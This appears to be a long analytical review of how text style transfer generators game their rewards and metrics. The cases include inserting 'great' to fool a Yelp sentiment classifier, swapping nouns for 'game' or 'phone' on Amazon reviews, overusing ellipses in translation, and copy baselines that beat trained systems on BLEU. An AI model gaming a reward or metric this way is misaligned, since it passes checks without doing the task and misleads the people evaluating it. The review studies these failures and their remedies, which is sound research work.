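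In translation, Wieting and colleagues compare the output with a human translation, so a perfect score means a correct answer. Without paired data, the output can only be compared with the source, so the content reward is highest when the generator changes nothing and penalises every change. Training therefore favours whichever change satisfies the classifier with the smallest penalty, and the penalty for adding one word is very small.

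In the patty example, the exploit's similarity advantage of 0.061 has a weight of 20, so it is worth 1.22. The classifier reward has a weight of 2, so the proper edit would need a log probability 0.61 higher to cancel that advantage. Even if the classifier were certain that the proper edit was positive, the exploit would earn more from these two rewards as long as the classifier gave it a probability above $e^{-0.61}\approx 0.54$. At the same weight, the BLEU gap would be worth almost three times as much as the similarity gap.

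This comparison is only rough, because the rewards reach the generator in different ways. The classifier's gradient passes back through each word. The similarity and fluency rewards apply to a whole sentence, and Liu and colleagues compute them only for the greedy output, which the generator builds by always taking its most probable next word. A single update therefore never includes similarity scores for both an insertion and a proper edit of the same source. The similarity reward is positive for almost any sensible output, so by itself it raises the probability of whatever the generator already writes, and more so when that is close to the source. If the generator has started to insert words, this would tend to reinforce the insertions.

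The length penalty hardly helps because one added word is enough to exploit the sentiment classifier, and in a 12-token sentence that word lowers the content reward by about 2%. Length penalties are better suited to exploits that need many words. In *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), a model trained to name the emotions in a video learned to list many emotion words, since each additional one might match the correct answer. *AffectGPT-RL* added length penalties to counter this.

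### Training a discriminator to spot the inserted word

Perplexity is an average, and an average can hide one strange word. Suppose a language model gives each of the ten tokens in the patty sentence a probability of 1/100, so that its perplexity is 100. Now suppose that "great" is as likely an opening as "just", but "a" is a hundred times less likely after "great". The perplexity becomes

$$\left(100^{9}\cdot 10{,}000\right)^{1/10}=10^{2.2}\approx 158$$

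A sentence in which every word had a probability of 1/158 would have the same perplexity with nothing obviously wrong with it. Perplexity also varies much more than this between ordinary sentences.

The fluency reward would penalise the exploit somewhat, but perhaps not enough. If ppl in the formula means the logarithm of perplexity, the penalty in this example is $2\ln 1.58\approx 0.92$, less than the 1.22 that the exploit gains in similarity. It probably does mean the logarithm, since raw perplexities in the hundreds would far outweigh the other rewards. Liu and colleagues say the fluency reward alone was not enough because perplexity is not sensitive enough to such a local feature.

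Their discriminator, a recurrent network, can learn whichever feature best separates real sentences from generated ones. Here that feature is easy to find, because a large share of the outputs are ordinary sentences with a word like "great" added to the front. Some real reviews also begin with "great", but the next word is usually something like "food" or "service". Suppose the discriminator learned to give the exploit a 1% chance of being real and the proper edit a 50% chance. At a weight of 0.5, the proper edit's discriminator reward would be higher by $0.5\ln 50\approx 1.96$, enough to outweigh the gain in similarity even without the fluency reward.

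Independent evidence suggests that this kind of classifier measures naturalness better than perplexity does. Mir and colleagues found that perplexity did not track their raters' judgments. They also trained classifiers to distinguish the source sentences from the outputs of three systems, and these agreed better with the raters. *Towards Robust and Semantically Organised Latent Representations for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* (2022) also evaluates fluency this way.

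Mir and colleagues also suggest removing or masking style words in both sentences before measuring content preservation, to avoid penalising necessary changes. This would make the exploit harder to catch. Removing the style words from "great this was my first stop" leaves a sentence identical to the source, so the exploit would score perfectly on content, and only a low naturalness score could expose it.

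Style Transformer's generator still appended stock praise even though its discriminators were trained alongside it. However, those discriminators also had to judge style, and the generator was not pretrained. The naturalness discriminator that worked here had a simpler task and was paired with a generator that already wrote good English. Like the cross-aligned autoencoder's discriminators, it never receives the source sentence, so only the similarity reward discourages natural sentences about the wrong subject.

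### What the ablations isolate

Liu and colleagues compare four versions of the system on Yelp. Here BLEU and similarity both compare the output with its source.

| Version | Accuracy | Perplexity | Self-BLEU | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only (cycle loss) | 91.7% | 392 | 51.2 | 76.2 |
| Similarity reward, no fluency rewards | 92.1% | 348 | 51.4 | 79.8 |
| BLEU as the content reward | 91.3% | 315 | 59.4 | 81.8 |
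| Final model | 94.2% | 292 | 52.6 | 81.6 |

Training with BLEU raised self-BLEU by almost seven points over the final model but left embedding similarity about the same, so the extra overlap seems to come more from copying than from preserving meaning better. Accuracy was also three points lower, and Liu and colleagues found training with BLEU unstable. They suggest that SIM gives the generator more freedom by putting less pressure on it to copy word sequences.

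The version trained with BLEU still produced more insertions than the final model. If it kept the fluency and naturalness rewards, as the comparison implies, those rewards were not enough to stop the exploit when the content reward favoured it more strongly. The choice of content reward and the discriminator both affected how often the model made these insertions.

The second row supports replacing the cycle loss with SIM, which improves similarity by 3.6 points without reducing accuracy. But the table measures similarity with the same metric used as the training reward, so some improvement was likely even if the outputs kept no more of the source's meaning. Self-BLEU, which was not used to train this version, barely changed.

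The table does not separate the effect of the discriminator from that of the fluency reward. Liu and colleagues describe both the version in the second row and the exploiting model as trained without their fluency rewards, but report accuracies of 92.1% and 95.2%, respectively. They do not explain the difference, which could come from other settings or from whether "fluency rewards" includes the discriminator. They do not report a model with the discriminator but no fluency reward, or the reverse, and they ran the deletion test on only two models. They say the fluency reward was insufficient on its own, which is plausible, but they give no figures for it.

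Liu and colleagues found weights with higher automatic scores, but higher scores did not always mean better outputs, so they read rewrites of the development sentences before choosing the final weights. This manual check may partly explain the final model's behaviour. Tuning the same rewards by accuracy, BLEU and perplexity alone could have left the exploit in place.

### How people rated the final model

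Crowdworkers rated 100 Yelp outputs from each of three systems, with three workers per output. They scored style and content on a scale of 1 to 3 and fluency on a scale of 0 to 1. B-GST uses a pretrained GPT generator in Li and colleagues' method of deleting style phrases and writing new ones.

| System | Style | Content | Fluency | Mean, with fluency rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style Transformer | 2.24 | 1.97 | 0.62 | 2.02 |
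| B-GST | 2.42 | 2.02 | 0.64 | 2.12 |
| Final model of Liu and colleagues | 2.42 | 2.04 | 0.66 | 2.14 |

The final model and B-GST are practically tied in the human ratings. Liu and colleagues mark their system as significantly better than the others on Amazon and on formality, but not on Yelp. The difference is much bigger on the automatic measures, with an accuracy of 94.2% against 86.0% for B-GST and a reference BLEU of 20.7 against 14.5. The raters nevertheless gave the two systems the same score for style, even after the discriminator had removed most of the insertions.

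The raters did not see the exploiting model's outputs. Liu and colleagues say that people can easily detect the trick, and readers of "great a frozen patty" will probably agree. But nobody measured how much an inserted word lowers separate ratings for style, content and fluency. A rater judging content alone might well give such a sentence full marks, because it keeps almost every word of the source.

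## Amazon reviews: replacing nouns with "game" and "phone"

On Amazon product reviews, the same kind of generator swapped nouns for "game" or "phone", because the style classifier had learned from the training data that sentences about games tend to be complaints and sentences about phones tend to be praise. These swaps changed what the sentences were about, whereas adding "great" to the front of Yelp sentences did not. Liu and colleagues traced the exploit to the data and greatly reduced it by updating the classifier during training, but some swapping remained.

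### How a product name becomes a sign of sentiment

Each sentence in the Amazon training data has a sentiment label but no label for the product. Li and colleagues noticed that some product genres have mostly positive reviews and others mostly negative ones. Liu and colleagues counted two words:

| Word | Count in positive sentences | Count in negative sentences |
|---|---|---|
| game | 58 | 7,548 |
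| phone | 8,947 | 2,742 |

The two halves of the data are almost the same size, so the ratio of a word's counts is close to the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule. The word "game" multiplies the odds that a sentence is negative by about 130, and "phone" multiplies the odds that it is positive by about 3.3. Li and colleagues' system treats a phrase as a marker of sentiment on Amazon if it is more than 5.5 times as frequent in one class as in the other. By that rule "game" is a negative phrase, so the system would delete it from a complaint, as it would "terrible".

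Suppose a classifier multiplies the odds contributed by each word, and "wonderfully" is 20 times as frequent in positive sentences as in negative ones (an invented figure). If every other word is neutral, the classifier gives a sentence with "wonderfully" a 5% chance of being negative. Adding "game" changes the odds to 130 to 20 in favor of negative, which raises the chance to 87% even though the sentence still contains its praise.

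The rule that "game" indicates a negative sentence holds for real reviews. More than 99% of the word's occurrences are in negative sentences, and a classifier that ignored it would do worse on held-out reviews. The rule fails when a generator can insert "game" into any sentence, whether or not the sentence expresses a complaint.

### What the generator wrote

Liu and colleagues trained one version of the second stage against a frozen classifier. They describe no other difference from their final model, so this version presumably also had the content, fluency and naturalness rewards. They print three of its rewrites. A warning not to waste time or money on "these jeans" became "don t need your time or money on these phones". Praise for a beef bolognese cooked in the oven became "i made beef bolognese in the game and it turned out wonderfully". A review that began "this one does the job" became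 "this game does the job i need it for".

The second and third outputs were supposed to be negative but are still praise. In the first output, the generator also removed "waste", perhaps because "phone" is a much weaker cue than "game" and could not outweigh it.

The other rewards do little to discourage this. Twelve of the thirteen tokens in the bolognese sentence are unchanged, so the content reward falls only a little. The naturalness discriminator can detect unnatural text such as "great a frozen patty", but "this game does the job i need it for" is an ordinary sentence about a different product. Reference BLEU was 29.0 for the exploiting model and 30.1 for the final one, a difference too small to stand out in a results table. The exploiting model's transfer accuracy was 83.2%, higher than that of any earlier system in the comparison.

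Liu and colleagues give counts of "game" and "phone" in the 500 positive and 500 negative test sentences and in several sets of rewrites, which show how common the swaps were. The Tag&Gen system replaces style phrases with a tag, then generates new text in place of the tag.

| Text | "game", positive | "phone", positive | "game", negative | "phone", negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test sentences | 0 | 20 | 10 | 6 |
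| Human rewrites | 1 | 18 | 10 | 6 |
| Frozen classifier | 291 | 190 | 0 | 4 |
| Updated classifier (final model) | 26 | 19 | 0 | 45 |
| B-GST | 55 | 13 | 0 | 44 |
| Tag&Gen | 69 | 14 | 0 | 5 |

In the column labels, "positive" describes the source sentence rather than the sentiment the rewrite was meant to have. This is clear from the human rewrites, because people who flip the sentiment of a review keep its product, and their counts almost match those of the test sentences column by column. This reading also agrees with Liu and colleagues' statement that the exploiting model wrote "game" 291 times for 500 positive reviews.

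The counts for "phone" don't fit. Read the same way as those for "game", they mean that the generator wrote "phone" 190 times when it was trying to sound negative and 4 times when it was trying to sound positive. But "phone" is a cue for positive sentiment, and in the printed example the generator wrote "phones" to make a complaint positive. Reversing the meaning of the columns would make the counts for "phone" fit, but those for "game" would no longer make sense. Most likely, the 190 and the 4 were swapped, since the other rows are consistent with the first reading. The printed numbers would also mean that "game" and "phone" together occur 481 times in 500 rewrites, which is hard to believe of a generator with a content reward. Counting the words in the model's outputs would settle whether the numbers were swapped, but the count of 291 for "game" doesn't depend on the answer.

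### A second classifier with the same flaw

As on Yelp, the reward classifier and the fastText classifier that Liu and colleagues used to measure accuracy were trained on the same reviews. To test whether the problem was specific to one architecture, they also fine-tuned BERT, a much larger pretrained network, as a third sentiment classifier.

| Rewrites | Accuracy, fastText | Accuracy, BERT |
|---|---|---|
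| Human | 43.0% | 51.3% |
| Final model | 62.2% | 57.6% |
| Exploiting model | 83.2% | 70.4% |

Both classifiers rank the rewrites in the same order, with the human rewrites last. Under BERT, the exploiting model's lead over the human rewrites shrinks from 40 points to 19, which is still large for a model that replaces nouns with "game". Testing with a different architecture can reveal exploits that depend on the peculiarities of one network, but not those that depend on a real regularity in the training data both classifiers share.

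Classifier errors on product names probably explain only part of the score for human rewrites. FastText assigns the wrong sentiment to 21.1% of the unchanged test sentences and 57% of the human rewrites. A classifier that relies on nouns should do badly on rewrites that keep the noun and reverse the opinion, but "game" and "phone" occur only 36 times in the test sentences. Other nouns may also be associated with one sentiment, and some of the rewrites may be weak. Li and colleagues' raters judged 44% of the human rewrites successful on Amazon and 75% on Yelp, although Li and colleagues warn against comparing ratings across datasets.

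They had already found that the classifier was useless for ranking systems on this data. Across the seven systems they tested, the rank correlation between classifier score and human ratings of sentiment was 0.99 on Yelp but −0.04 on Amazon. The cross-aligned autoencoder had the highest classifier score on Amazon, 74.1%, but a human success rate of only 7%, while their own best system scored 48.0% and had a success rate of 29%. In the outputs, they found that their systems wrote negative reviews of products that the training data mostly praised, and that the classifier's predictions on such sentences were often unreliable. Liu and colleagues showed that a generator rewarded by the classifier learns to exploit the same weakness.

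### Updating the classifier during training

Liu and colleagues' remedy is to keep training the style classifier against the generator. Their classifier $f$ takes a sentence and a proposed style and gives the probability that they match. For a real sentence $x$ of style $s$ and the generator's rewrite $\tilde{x}$ in the other style $\bar{s}$, the classifier learns to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log f(x,s)+\log\left(1-f(x,\bar{s})\right)+\log\left(1-f(\tilde{x},\bar{s})\right)\right]$$

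The first two terms are ordinary classification. The third teaches the classifier to reject the generator's current outputs, whatever they are.

The published counts give a rough idea of how strong the correction is. "Game" appears in about 2.7% of real negative sentences and 0.02% of real positive ones, if no sentence contains it twice. Consider a classifier that goes by this word alone. Trained only on real sentences, it gives a sentence with "game" a probability of $2.7/(2.7+0.02)\approx 0.99$ of being negative. The exploiting generator writes the word in 58% of its outputs. When those outputs join the training data as false examples, the probability becomes

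$$\frac{2.7}{2.7+0.02+58}\approx 0.04$$

The most profitable word in the vocabulary has become one of the worst, and the generator has to find another way to sound negative.

The final model's outputs contain "game" 26 times, down from 291. Accuracy also fell, from 83.2% to 62.2%, which is below the model's 68.4% after its first stage of training. This drop equals 210 of the 1,000 test outputs. The exploiting model's outputs contain "game" or "phone" up to 485 times, so replacing nouns with these words could account for the entire drop, but these figures are not enough to establish that it does.

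Human ratings support the lower-scoring model. Crowdworkers rated Amazon outputs on the same scales as the Yelp ones:

| System | Automatic accuracy | Style, human | Content, human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag&Gen | 79.9% | 1.98 | 1.95 |
| B-GST | 60.3% | 2.04 | 1.77 |
| Final model of Liu and colleagues | 62.2% | 2.09 | 2.10 |

Tag&Gen leads by almost 18 points on the classifier, but human raters gave it the lowest score for style. The differences in the style ratings are small, and Liu and colleagues report significance only for the mean of all three ratings, so the safe conclusion is that raters saw no improvement in style to match the 18-point lead. The raters did not judge the exploiting model, so we can compare it with the final model only by the noun counts and the printed examples.

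### Gong and colleagues' version of the remedy

Gong and colleagues also go on training their style discriminator, with transferred sentences as adversarial samples. When they trained it only once, before the generator, the generator learned to maximise the style reward, but its sentences still did not have the target style. With $K$ real sentences of the target style and $K$ generated ones, the discriminator $D$ minimises

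$$L_D=-\frac{1}{K}\left[\sum_{k}\log D\left(Y^{(k)}_{\text{human}}\right)+\sum_{k}\log\left(1-D\left(Y^{(k)}_{\text{model}}\right)\right)\right]$$

This loss has no term for real sentences in the source style, which Liu and colleagues include in every update. After pretraining, $D$ only has to distinguish human writing in the target style from the generator's output. It can do this using any trace of machine generation, so it may gradually stop measuring style. Dai and colleagues' ablation points to the same risk: Style Transformer's accuracy halved when all of its discriminator's true examples were human-written. Gong and colleagues' reward offers some protection because it also includes a language model's score and a measure of the distance between the word vectors of source and output, each with half the weight of style.

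On Yelp, a separate classifier assigned the target style to 98% of their negative-to-positive outputs and 99% of their positive-to-negative outputs, compared with 84% in both directions for the cross-aligned autoencoder. Annotators who saw source and output side by side picked the output as closer to the target style about 90% of the time, and rated its similarity in meaning at about 5.2 out of 6. The style question is lenient, however, since a complaint with "great" in front of it would probably also look more positive than the original.

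In their main results, Gong and colleagues compare the full system with two earlier ones but not with a version whose discriminator is frozen, so the results do not show how much updating the discriminator contributed. They tested on Yelp and the Family & Relationships half of GYAFC, not on the Amazon data, and neither experiment shows whether the updates would stop a generator from changing the product.

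### What updating cannot repair

An ideal updated classifier would stop pushing the generator away from "game" once the generator wrote the word in 2.7% of its negative outputs, as often as real negative reviews contain it. The classifier would then give $2.7/(2.7+0.02+2.7)\approx 0.5$, which is no better than chance. But none of the 500 positive test sentences contains "game", so at that rate the generator would still turn about 14 of them into sentences about games.

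The final model wrote "game" 26 times. It also wrote "phone" 45 times when making negative sentences positive, although the source sentences contained the word 6 times and real positive reviews would contain it about 16 times. So the updates removed most of the exploit, but the final model still uses both nouns more often than real reviews do.

Its rewrites of real complaints about games are more informative. Ten negative test sentences contain "game", and the human rewriters kept the word in all ten, but the final model removed it from all of them. This is expected if the generator's outputs have to resemble real positive reviews, which hardly ever contain the word. The classifier penalises a faithful rewrite such as "this is the best game i have come across" because its subject is unusual in positive reviews. Updating the classifier does not help, because the real sentences in each update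 have the same imbalance. B-GST and Tag&Gen also remove the word from all ten, which suggests that the imbalance can affect a system through its choice of style phrases as well as through a classifier reward.

*Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (Cohen, Luck and Honari, 2018) describes the same problem in image systems that learn to match their outputs to a target collection. If sick patients are over- or under-represented in that collection, the system may add or remove signs of disease, and the paper recommends that doctors not interpret translated images directly.

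Updating the training classifier also leaves the evaluation classifier unchanged. FastText still treats "game" as a sign of negative sentiment, so the 26 uses of "game" somewhat raise the final model's 62.2% score, and undeserved penalties for keeping the original product somewhat lower it.

To separate sentiment from product, a classifier needs information that the sentiment labels don't contain. Discarding sentences until "game" is equally common in both classes would leave 58 on each side, and someone would have to repeat this for every product name that is more common in one class. Shen, Barzilay and Jaakkola, in *Text Style Transfer with Confounders*, instead divide the reviews by product category. In their experiment, the negative reviews are about clothing and kitchenware and the positive ones about electronics and phones, so category and sentiment are completely confounded. They pair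 each negative category with each positive one and train a style classifier that must be optimal for all four pairs at once. A classifier that relied on the word "phone" would do well in two pairs and fail in the others. A second classifier learns what else separates the two groups, and the generator is rewarded for changing the first classifier's prediction without changing the second's.

In a simpler experiment, they ended every negative Yelp sentence with a full stop and most positive ones with an exclamation mark. Guided by an ordinary classifier, the generator turned "the sales people here are terrible ." into "the sales people here are amazing !". The full method also wrote "amazing" but kept the full stop. In the category experiment, He and colleagues' system, which uses language models and has no such protection, rewrote "this shirt was too tight" as "this case was great". But the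 full method can only protect what the grouping of the data exposes, and the standard Amazon split has no categories.

Other researchers have worked on the same separation. *Controlling Directions Orthogonal to a Classifier* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2022) gives a general way to build a classifier from everything that a given classifier does not use. *A Causal Lens for Controllable Text Generation* (2022) models category as a hidden variable that influences both text and sentiment, and treats style transfer as the question of what the text would have been if only the sentiment had differed.

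### The same failure in machine translation

Generators can also learn to overuse a harmless statistical cue in tasks other than style transfer. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, trained a Chinese-to-English translation system on a reward learned from expert annotations. The experts had marked up to five errors in each translation, and a scorer learned to predict whether each word lay outside any error. In the annotated data, 98.3% of ellipses ("...") were free of errors. An ellipsis is rarely wrong where a translator has chosen to put one, just as "game" rarely appears in positive reviews.

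During reinforcement learning, the share of translations containing an ellipsis rose to more than three quarters, and the scorer gave the ellipses a reward close to 1 throughout. BLEU against reference translations did not exceed 21.0 in any run, compared with 23.1 before this training. Pang and colleagues penalized straying from the original translation system, with a coefficient 100 times that of one well-known system for training chat assistants, but this didn't prevent the exploit.

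In other runs the system overused "conduct" or "in accordance with". "Conduct" made up only 0.01% of the annotated words, but about 95% of its occurrences were free of errors, and the system began to write that countries "have been able to conduct the evidence". Pang and colleagues suspect that suppressing particular words would only lead the generator to overuse others, perhaps less obvious ones. If so, a list of forbidden nouns might not have been enough for the Amazon reviews.

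High accuracy on held-out data does not rule out an exploitable flaw either. Pang and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise valid Sudoku grids, using a million examples of which they had deliberately mislabelled 500, all grids ending in 7. The classifier was 99.3% accurate on test data, yet it accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that they tested. A generator trained with this classifier as its reward soon ended about 85% of its grids in 7, and fewer than 15% were valid.

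Pang and colleagues discuss several remedies, including a discriminator that separates generated text from real text, but they expect it to catch only bad outputs that are easy to identify. They consider it more effective to have people label the generator's latest outputs and to retrain the reward on those labels. In the Amazon case, Liu and colleagues' automatic update marks every rewrite as a failure, including the good ones, whereas a person would label the bolognese sentence positive and a fair complaint about a phone negative. The classifier would then have examples in which the opinion is not the one it associates with the product. Pang and colleagues' main concern is the cost, since labelling translations may require bilingual speakers. Judging whether a product review is happy or unhappy is much cheaper, but people would have to keep labelling new outputs as the generator changes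 throughout training.

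## Scoring systems that transfer nothing

Paying people to label every new batch of outputs is expensive, so researchers mostly compare systems by transfer accuracy, BLEU, embedding similarity and perplexity. Many also train generators on these metrics. A program that returns its input unchanged can do well on several of them, and on reference BLEU it beats systems built for the task. A generator can get the same scores by learning to copy its input.

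### Copying the input

The simplest system that transfers nothing returns the source sentence unchanged. Pang and Gimpel scored it on the 1,000 Yelp test sentences, using the human rewrites that Li and colleagues collected.

| Output | Reference BLEU | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Source sentence, unchanged | 31.4 | 2.4% |
| Pang and Gimpel's model with the highest BLEU | 22.5 | 84.3% |
| Yang and colleagues, language model and classifier | 22.3 | 90.0% |
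| Li and colleagues, phrase swapping | 18.0 | 86.7% |
| Cross-aligned autoencoder | 4.9 | 81.8% |

The accuracies come from different classifiers and are only roughly comparable, but the BLEU scores put the copy first by almost nine points.

People who rewrite a review sentence tend to change only a few words, so the source already overlaps with the human rewrite. Suppose the source is "the service was slow" and the human rewrite is "the service was fast". "The service was quick" is just as good, but it shares the same three words with the rewrite as an unchanged copy of the source does, so it scores no higher. "They served us quickly" shares none and scores 0. A system can beat the copy only by guessing the rewriter's exact words, and other changes leave its overlap the same or reduce it. BLEU can also fall as accuracy rises within a single model. Pang and Gimpel picked three checkpoints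 of M7, their variant with all four added losses. As accuracy rose from 81.4% to 83.9% and 90.1%, BLEU fell from 17.0 to 16.3 and 12.9.

Accuracy gives a low score to a system that copies its input, but it also gives low scores to human rewrites. In Liu and colleagues' Yelp results, the classifier puts 70.7% of the human rewrites in the target style, a lower share than for any trained system they list. On Amazon it accepts only 43%. Some of the rewrites are weak, as Li and colleagues' raters found, but a generator whose accuracy rises from the human score of 71% to 94% is unlikely to have gained those 23 points by writing more like people.

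### How researchers evaluated their systems

Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020), in *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*, surveyed the evaluations in 23 earlier papers.

| Practice | Papers, out of 23 |
|---|---|
| Measured accuracy with a one-layer convolutional network | 14 |
| Measured content with BLEU or similar word overlap | 15 |
| Measured fluency automatically | 10 |
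| Asked people to judge outputs | 17 |
| Combined the measures into one score | 5 |
| Combined them sentence by sentence | 3 |

Nine of the ten automatic fluency measures were perplexity. The three papers in the last row all followed Li and colleagues, who had raters score each output for style, content and fluency. An output counted as successful only if it did well on all three. No paper in the survey combined automatic measures in this way, so a reader with only the automatic scores could not tell whether the outputs that scored well for style were also the ones that preserved the content.

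### Averages over a whole test set

In an invented example, a system is supposed to make four complaints positive. It copies two of them and answers the other two with unrelated praise, so it transfers none of them.

| Source | Output | Accuracy | Similarity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the soup was cold | the soup was cold | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| the waiter ignored us | the waiter ignored us | 0 | 1 | 0 |
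| our room smelled damp | best haircut in town | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| the parcel came late | we love this bakery | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | | **0.5** | **0.5** | **0** |

Another system could rewrite two complaints perfectly and score 0 on both measures for the other two. It would have the same average accuracy and similarity, but its average product would be 0.5. If each sentence has an accuracy of 0 or 1 and a similarity between 0 and 1, with averages $a$ and $s$, then the average product is at least $\max(0, a+s-1)$ and at most $\min(a, s)$. The average product is therefore at least 0.8 when both averages are 0.9, but it can be 0 when both are 0.5.

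A training signal that adds up separate rewards has a similar weakness, because its expected value depends only on the average of each reward. The usual classifier reward is a log probability, which heavily penalizes copying, since a copy with a target-style probability of 0.01 gets −4.6. But an unrelated sentence in the target style loses only its content reward. DualRL avoids this by taking the harmonic mean of the scores for each sentence.

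Krishna and colleagues built a half-copying system as a naive baseline. For each input, it returns either the input unchanged or a random sentence from the target-style collection. They used validation data to set the share of inputs copied, which was 40% for GYAFC and 50% for a dataset of Shakespeare's lines and their modern versions.

They compared it with Subramanian and colleagues' back-translation system and with He and colleagues' system, which uses language models. To measure accuracy and fluency, they fine-tuned RoBERTa, a large pretrained network, once to recognise style and once to recognise grammatically acceptable sentences. They measured similarity to the human rewrites with SIM, the embedding model that Liu and colleagues used as a reward. These are the results on GYAFC's Entertainment & Music sentences:

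| System | Accuracy | Similarity | Fluency | Geometric mean of the averages | Joint score $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 5.2 | 80.1 | 88.4 | 33.3 | 4.2 |
| Naive baseline | 58.9 | 38.9 | 89.1 | 58.9 | 7.3 |
| Subramanian and colleagues | 78.5 | 49.1 | 52.5 | 58.7 | 20.0 |
| He and colleagues | 78.0 | 47.7 | 53.7 | 58.5 | 18.6 |
| Human rewrites | 93.3 | 100 | 89.7 | 94.2 | 83.8 |

A program that never transfers anything has a higher geometric mean of the three averages than both trained systems, but only by 0.2 and 0.4 points. On the Shakespeare data, it scores 51.6, above Subramanian and colleagues' system (50.8) but below He and colleagues' (53.5). It does well on fluency because it returns only sentences that people wrote. On accuracy and similarity alone, its geometric mean would be about 48, against 62 and 61 for the trained systems. The comparison shows that averaging lets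 the fluency of untouched human text make up for the missing rewrites, not that the trained systems are useless.

### Scoring each sentence on all three measures

The last column is Krishna and colleagues' remedy, which multiplies the measures for each sentence before averaging over the test set $X$:

$$J=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\text{ACC}(x)\cdot\text{SIM}(x)\cdot\text{FL}(x)$$

ACC and FL are 0 or 1, so a sentence with the wrong style or bad grammar adds nothing to the score. The baseline scores 7.3 because its copies fail on accuracy and its random sentences have very low similarity.

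Krishna and colleagues also computed $J$ for published outputs of ten earlier systems on GYAFC's Family & Relationships sentences. The naive baseline scored 8.5 and beat eight of the ten, all but DualRL (21.7) and the unsupervised translation system of Zhang and colleagues (22.1). Copying scored 6.4, because the classifier already puts 8% of the source sentences in the target style, and still beat seven systems, including the cross-aligned autoencoder (5.2) and Xu and colleagues' word-deletion system (2.2). Several of the eight systems that lost to the naive baseline were designed with sentiment in mind. The same eight lose to it when BLEU replaces SIM as the similarity measure.

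The joint score is much less effective against a trick that works on each sentence. *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2025) cites an earlier warning that a program could game the evaluation by adding style words to the source sentence. Liu and colleagues' generator learned to do almost exactly this on Yelp. Only the fluency term can reject such outputs.

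The noun swaps on Amazon could score well on all three terms, because many of the sentences are grammatical and close to their sources, and the classifier counts the new noun as a sign of the target style. Multiplying the scores for each sentence does not correct errors in them.

### Pang and Gimpel's combined score

Pang and Gimpel had earlier proposed a single score with minimum standards for each measure, which they fitted to human preferences. With their fitted values it is

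$$\text{GM}=\Big([100\,\text{Acc}-63]_+\cdot[100\,\text{Sim}-71]_+\cdot\min\{[97-\text{PPL}]_+,\,[\text{PPL}+37]_+\}\Big)^{1/3}$$

where $[u]_+$ is $u$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The score is 0 if accuracy is 63% or lower, if similarity is 0.71 or lower, or if perplexity is 97 or higher. A system can't buy its way out of one failure with a high mark elsewhere, as it can with an ordinary geometric mean.

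The last factor measures fluency. It peaks at 67 when perplexity is 30 and falls on either side. The fall below 30 is Pang and Gimpel's penalty for abnormally low perplexity, but the penalty is mild with the fitted values. The original autoencoder had a perplexity of 22.3 on the Dickens and modern fiction data and scored 8.8, compared with 9.5 without the penalty. Even a perplexity of 1, the lowest possible, would reduce the score by only about 17% compared with a perplexity of 30.

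To find the four values, Pang and Gimpel sampled 300 pairs of outputs from their models on Yelp and on the fiction data, and asked annotators which output in each pair was better. They then adjusted the values so that the preferred output would score at least one point higher. In a separate check, the score matched the human preference for 258 of 300 pairs (86%), where guessing would give 50%.

This is a good result for a formula with four free parameters, though some of the pairs were probably easy. The outputs came from four variants with nearly equal accuracy, and one of them, the original autoencoder, is much worse than the others at preserving content. Pang and Gimpel do not say whether the 300 pairs in the check differ from the 300 they used for fitting.

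They define the score for a single sentence, but putting a model's average accuracy, similarity and perplexity into the formula reproduces the scores in their model comparison (10.0 for the original autoencoder and 22.8 for M7). Those scores therefore have the weakness that Krishna and colleagues criticise. The thresholds block an even mixture of copies and random sentences, whose accuracy is only about 50%, but they do not block every mixture.

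Suppose a system copies a quarter of the Yelp inputs and returns random reviews of the target sentiment for the rest. Assume also that an unrelated review has a similarity of 0.65 to the source, which is the average for the autoencoder's outputs after half an epoch. Accuracy is then about 74%, similarity is about 0.74, and perplexity is about 27, the same as for real reviews. The combined score is 12.4, which is higher than the autoencoder's 10.0 but well below M7's 22.8. If the similarity of unrelated reviews is lower than the assumed 0.65, the score could fall to 0.

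Pang and Gimpel recommend their measures for tuning models and choosing between checkpoints, even on test data, because the measures need no human rewrites. But choosing models by score can favor those that exploit the score's weaknesses. Selecting by accuracy alone, for example, resulted in the checkpoint that praised the food regardless of the source sentence.

### Training on paraphrases

Krishna and colleagues also built a three-step system, STRAP (Style Transfer via Paraphrasing), that never receives a style classifier's score during training. They argue that style transfer should preserve meaning, so they exclude sentiment transfer and treat the task as paraphrasing.

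1. They fine-tune GPT-2 to paraphrase. The training pairs come from a collection of 51 million sentences matched with machine-made paraphrases, from which they keep about 75,000 pairs that agree in meaning but differ strongly in wording and word order.
2. They paraphrase every sentence in each style's collection, which removes much of the style. For each style they then train a separate GPT-2 model to recover the original sentence from its paraphrase.
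3. To transfer a sentence, they paraphrase it and give the result to the model for the target style.

The second step resembles back-translation. In one example the system turned the tweet "yall kissing before marriage?" into the Shakespearean "And you kiss'd before your nuptial?"

STRAP's accuracy on the GYAFC sentences is 67.7%, about ten points below the systems of Subramanian et al. and He et al., but its joint score is 45.5, compared with 20.0 and 18.6 for theirs. Crowdworkers' judgments supported the joint score. They compared 150 outputs per system with their sources and judged whether each was a paraphrase and whether it was grammatical.

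| System | GYAFC: accuracy | GYAFC: paraphrase | GYAFC: all three | Shakespeare: accuracy | Shakespeare: paraphrase | Shakespeare: all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subramanian and colleagues | 77.3% | 22.7% | 7.3% | 69.3% | 20.7% | 7.3% |
| He and colleagues | 78.0% | 24.0% | 10.0% | 65.3% | 37.3% | 9.3% |
| STRAP | 71.3% | 76.0% | 41.3% | 70.7% | 79.3% | 47.3% |

An output met all three criteria if it was a grammatical paraphrase of the source and the classifier assigned it to the target style. On GYAFC, the classifier assigned close to 80% of the two earlier systems' outputs to the target style, but fewer than a quarter of the outputs kept the meaning of the source. Krishna and colleagues did not ask people to judge style because they thought untrained workers would find it too hard, so the style results still rest on one classifier.

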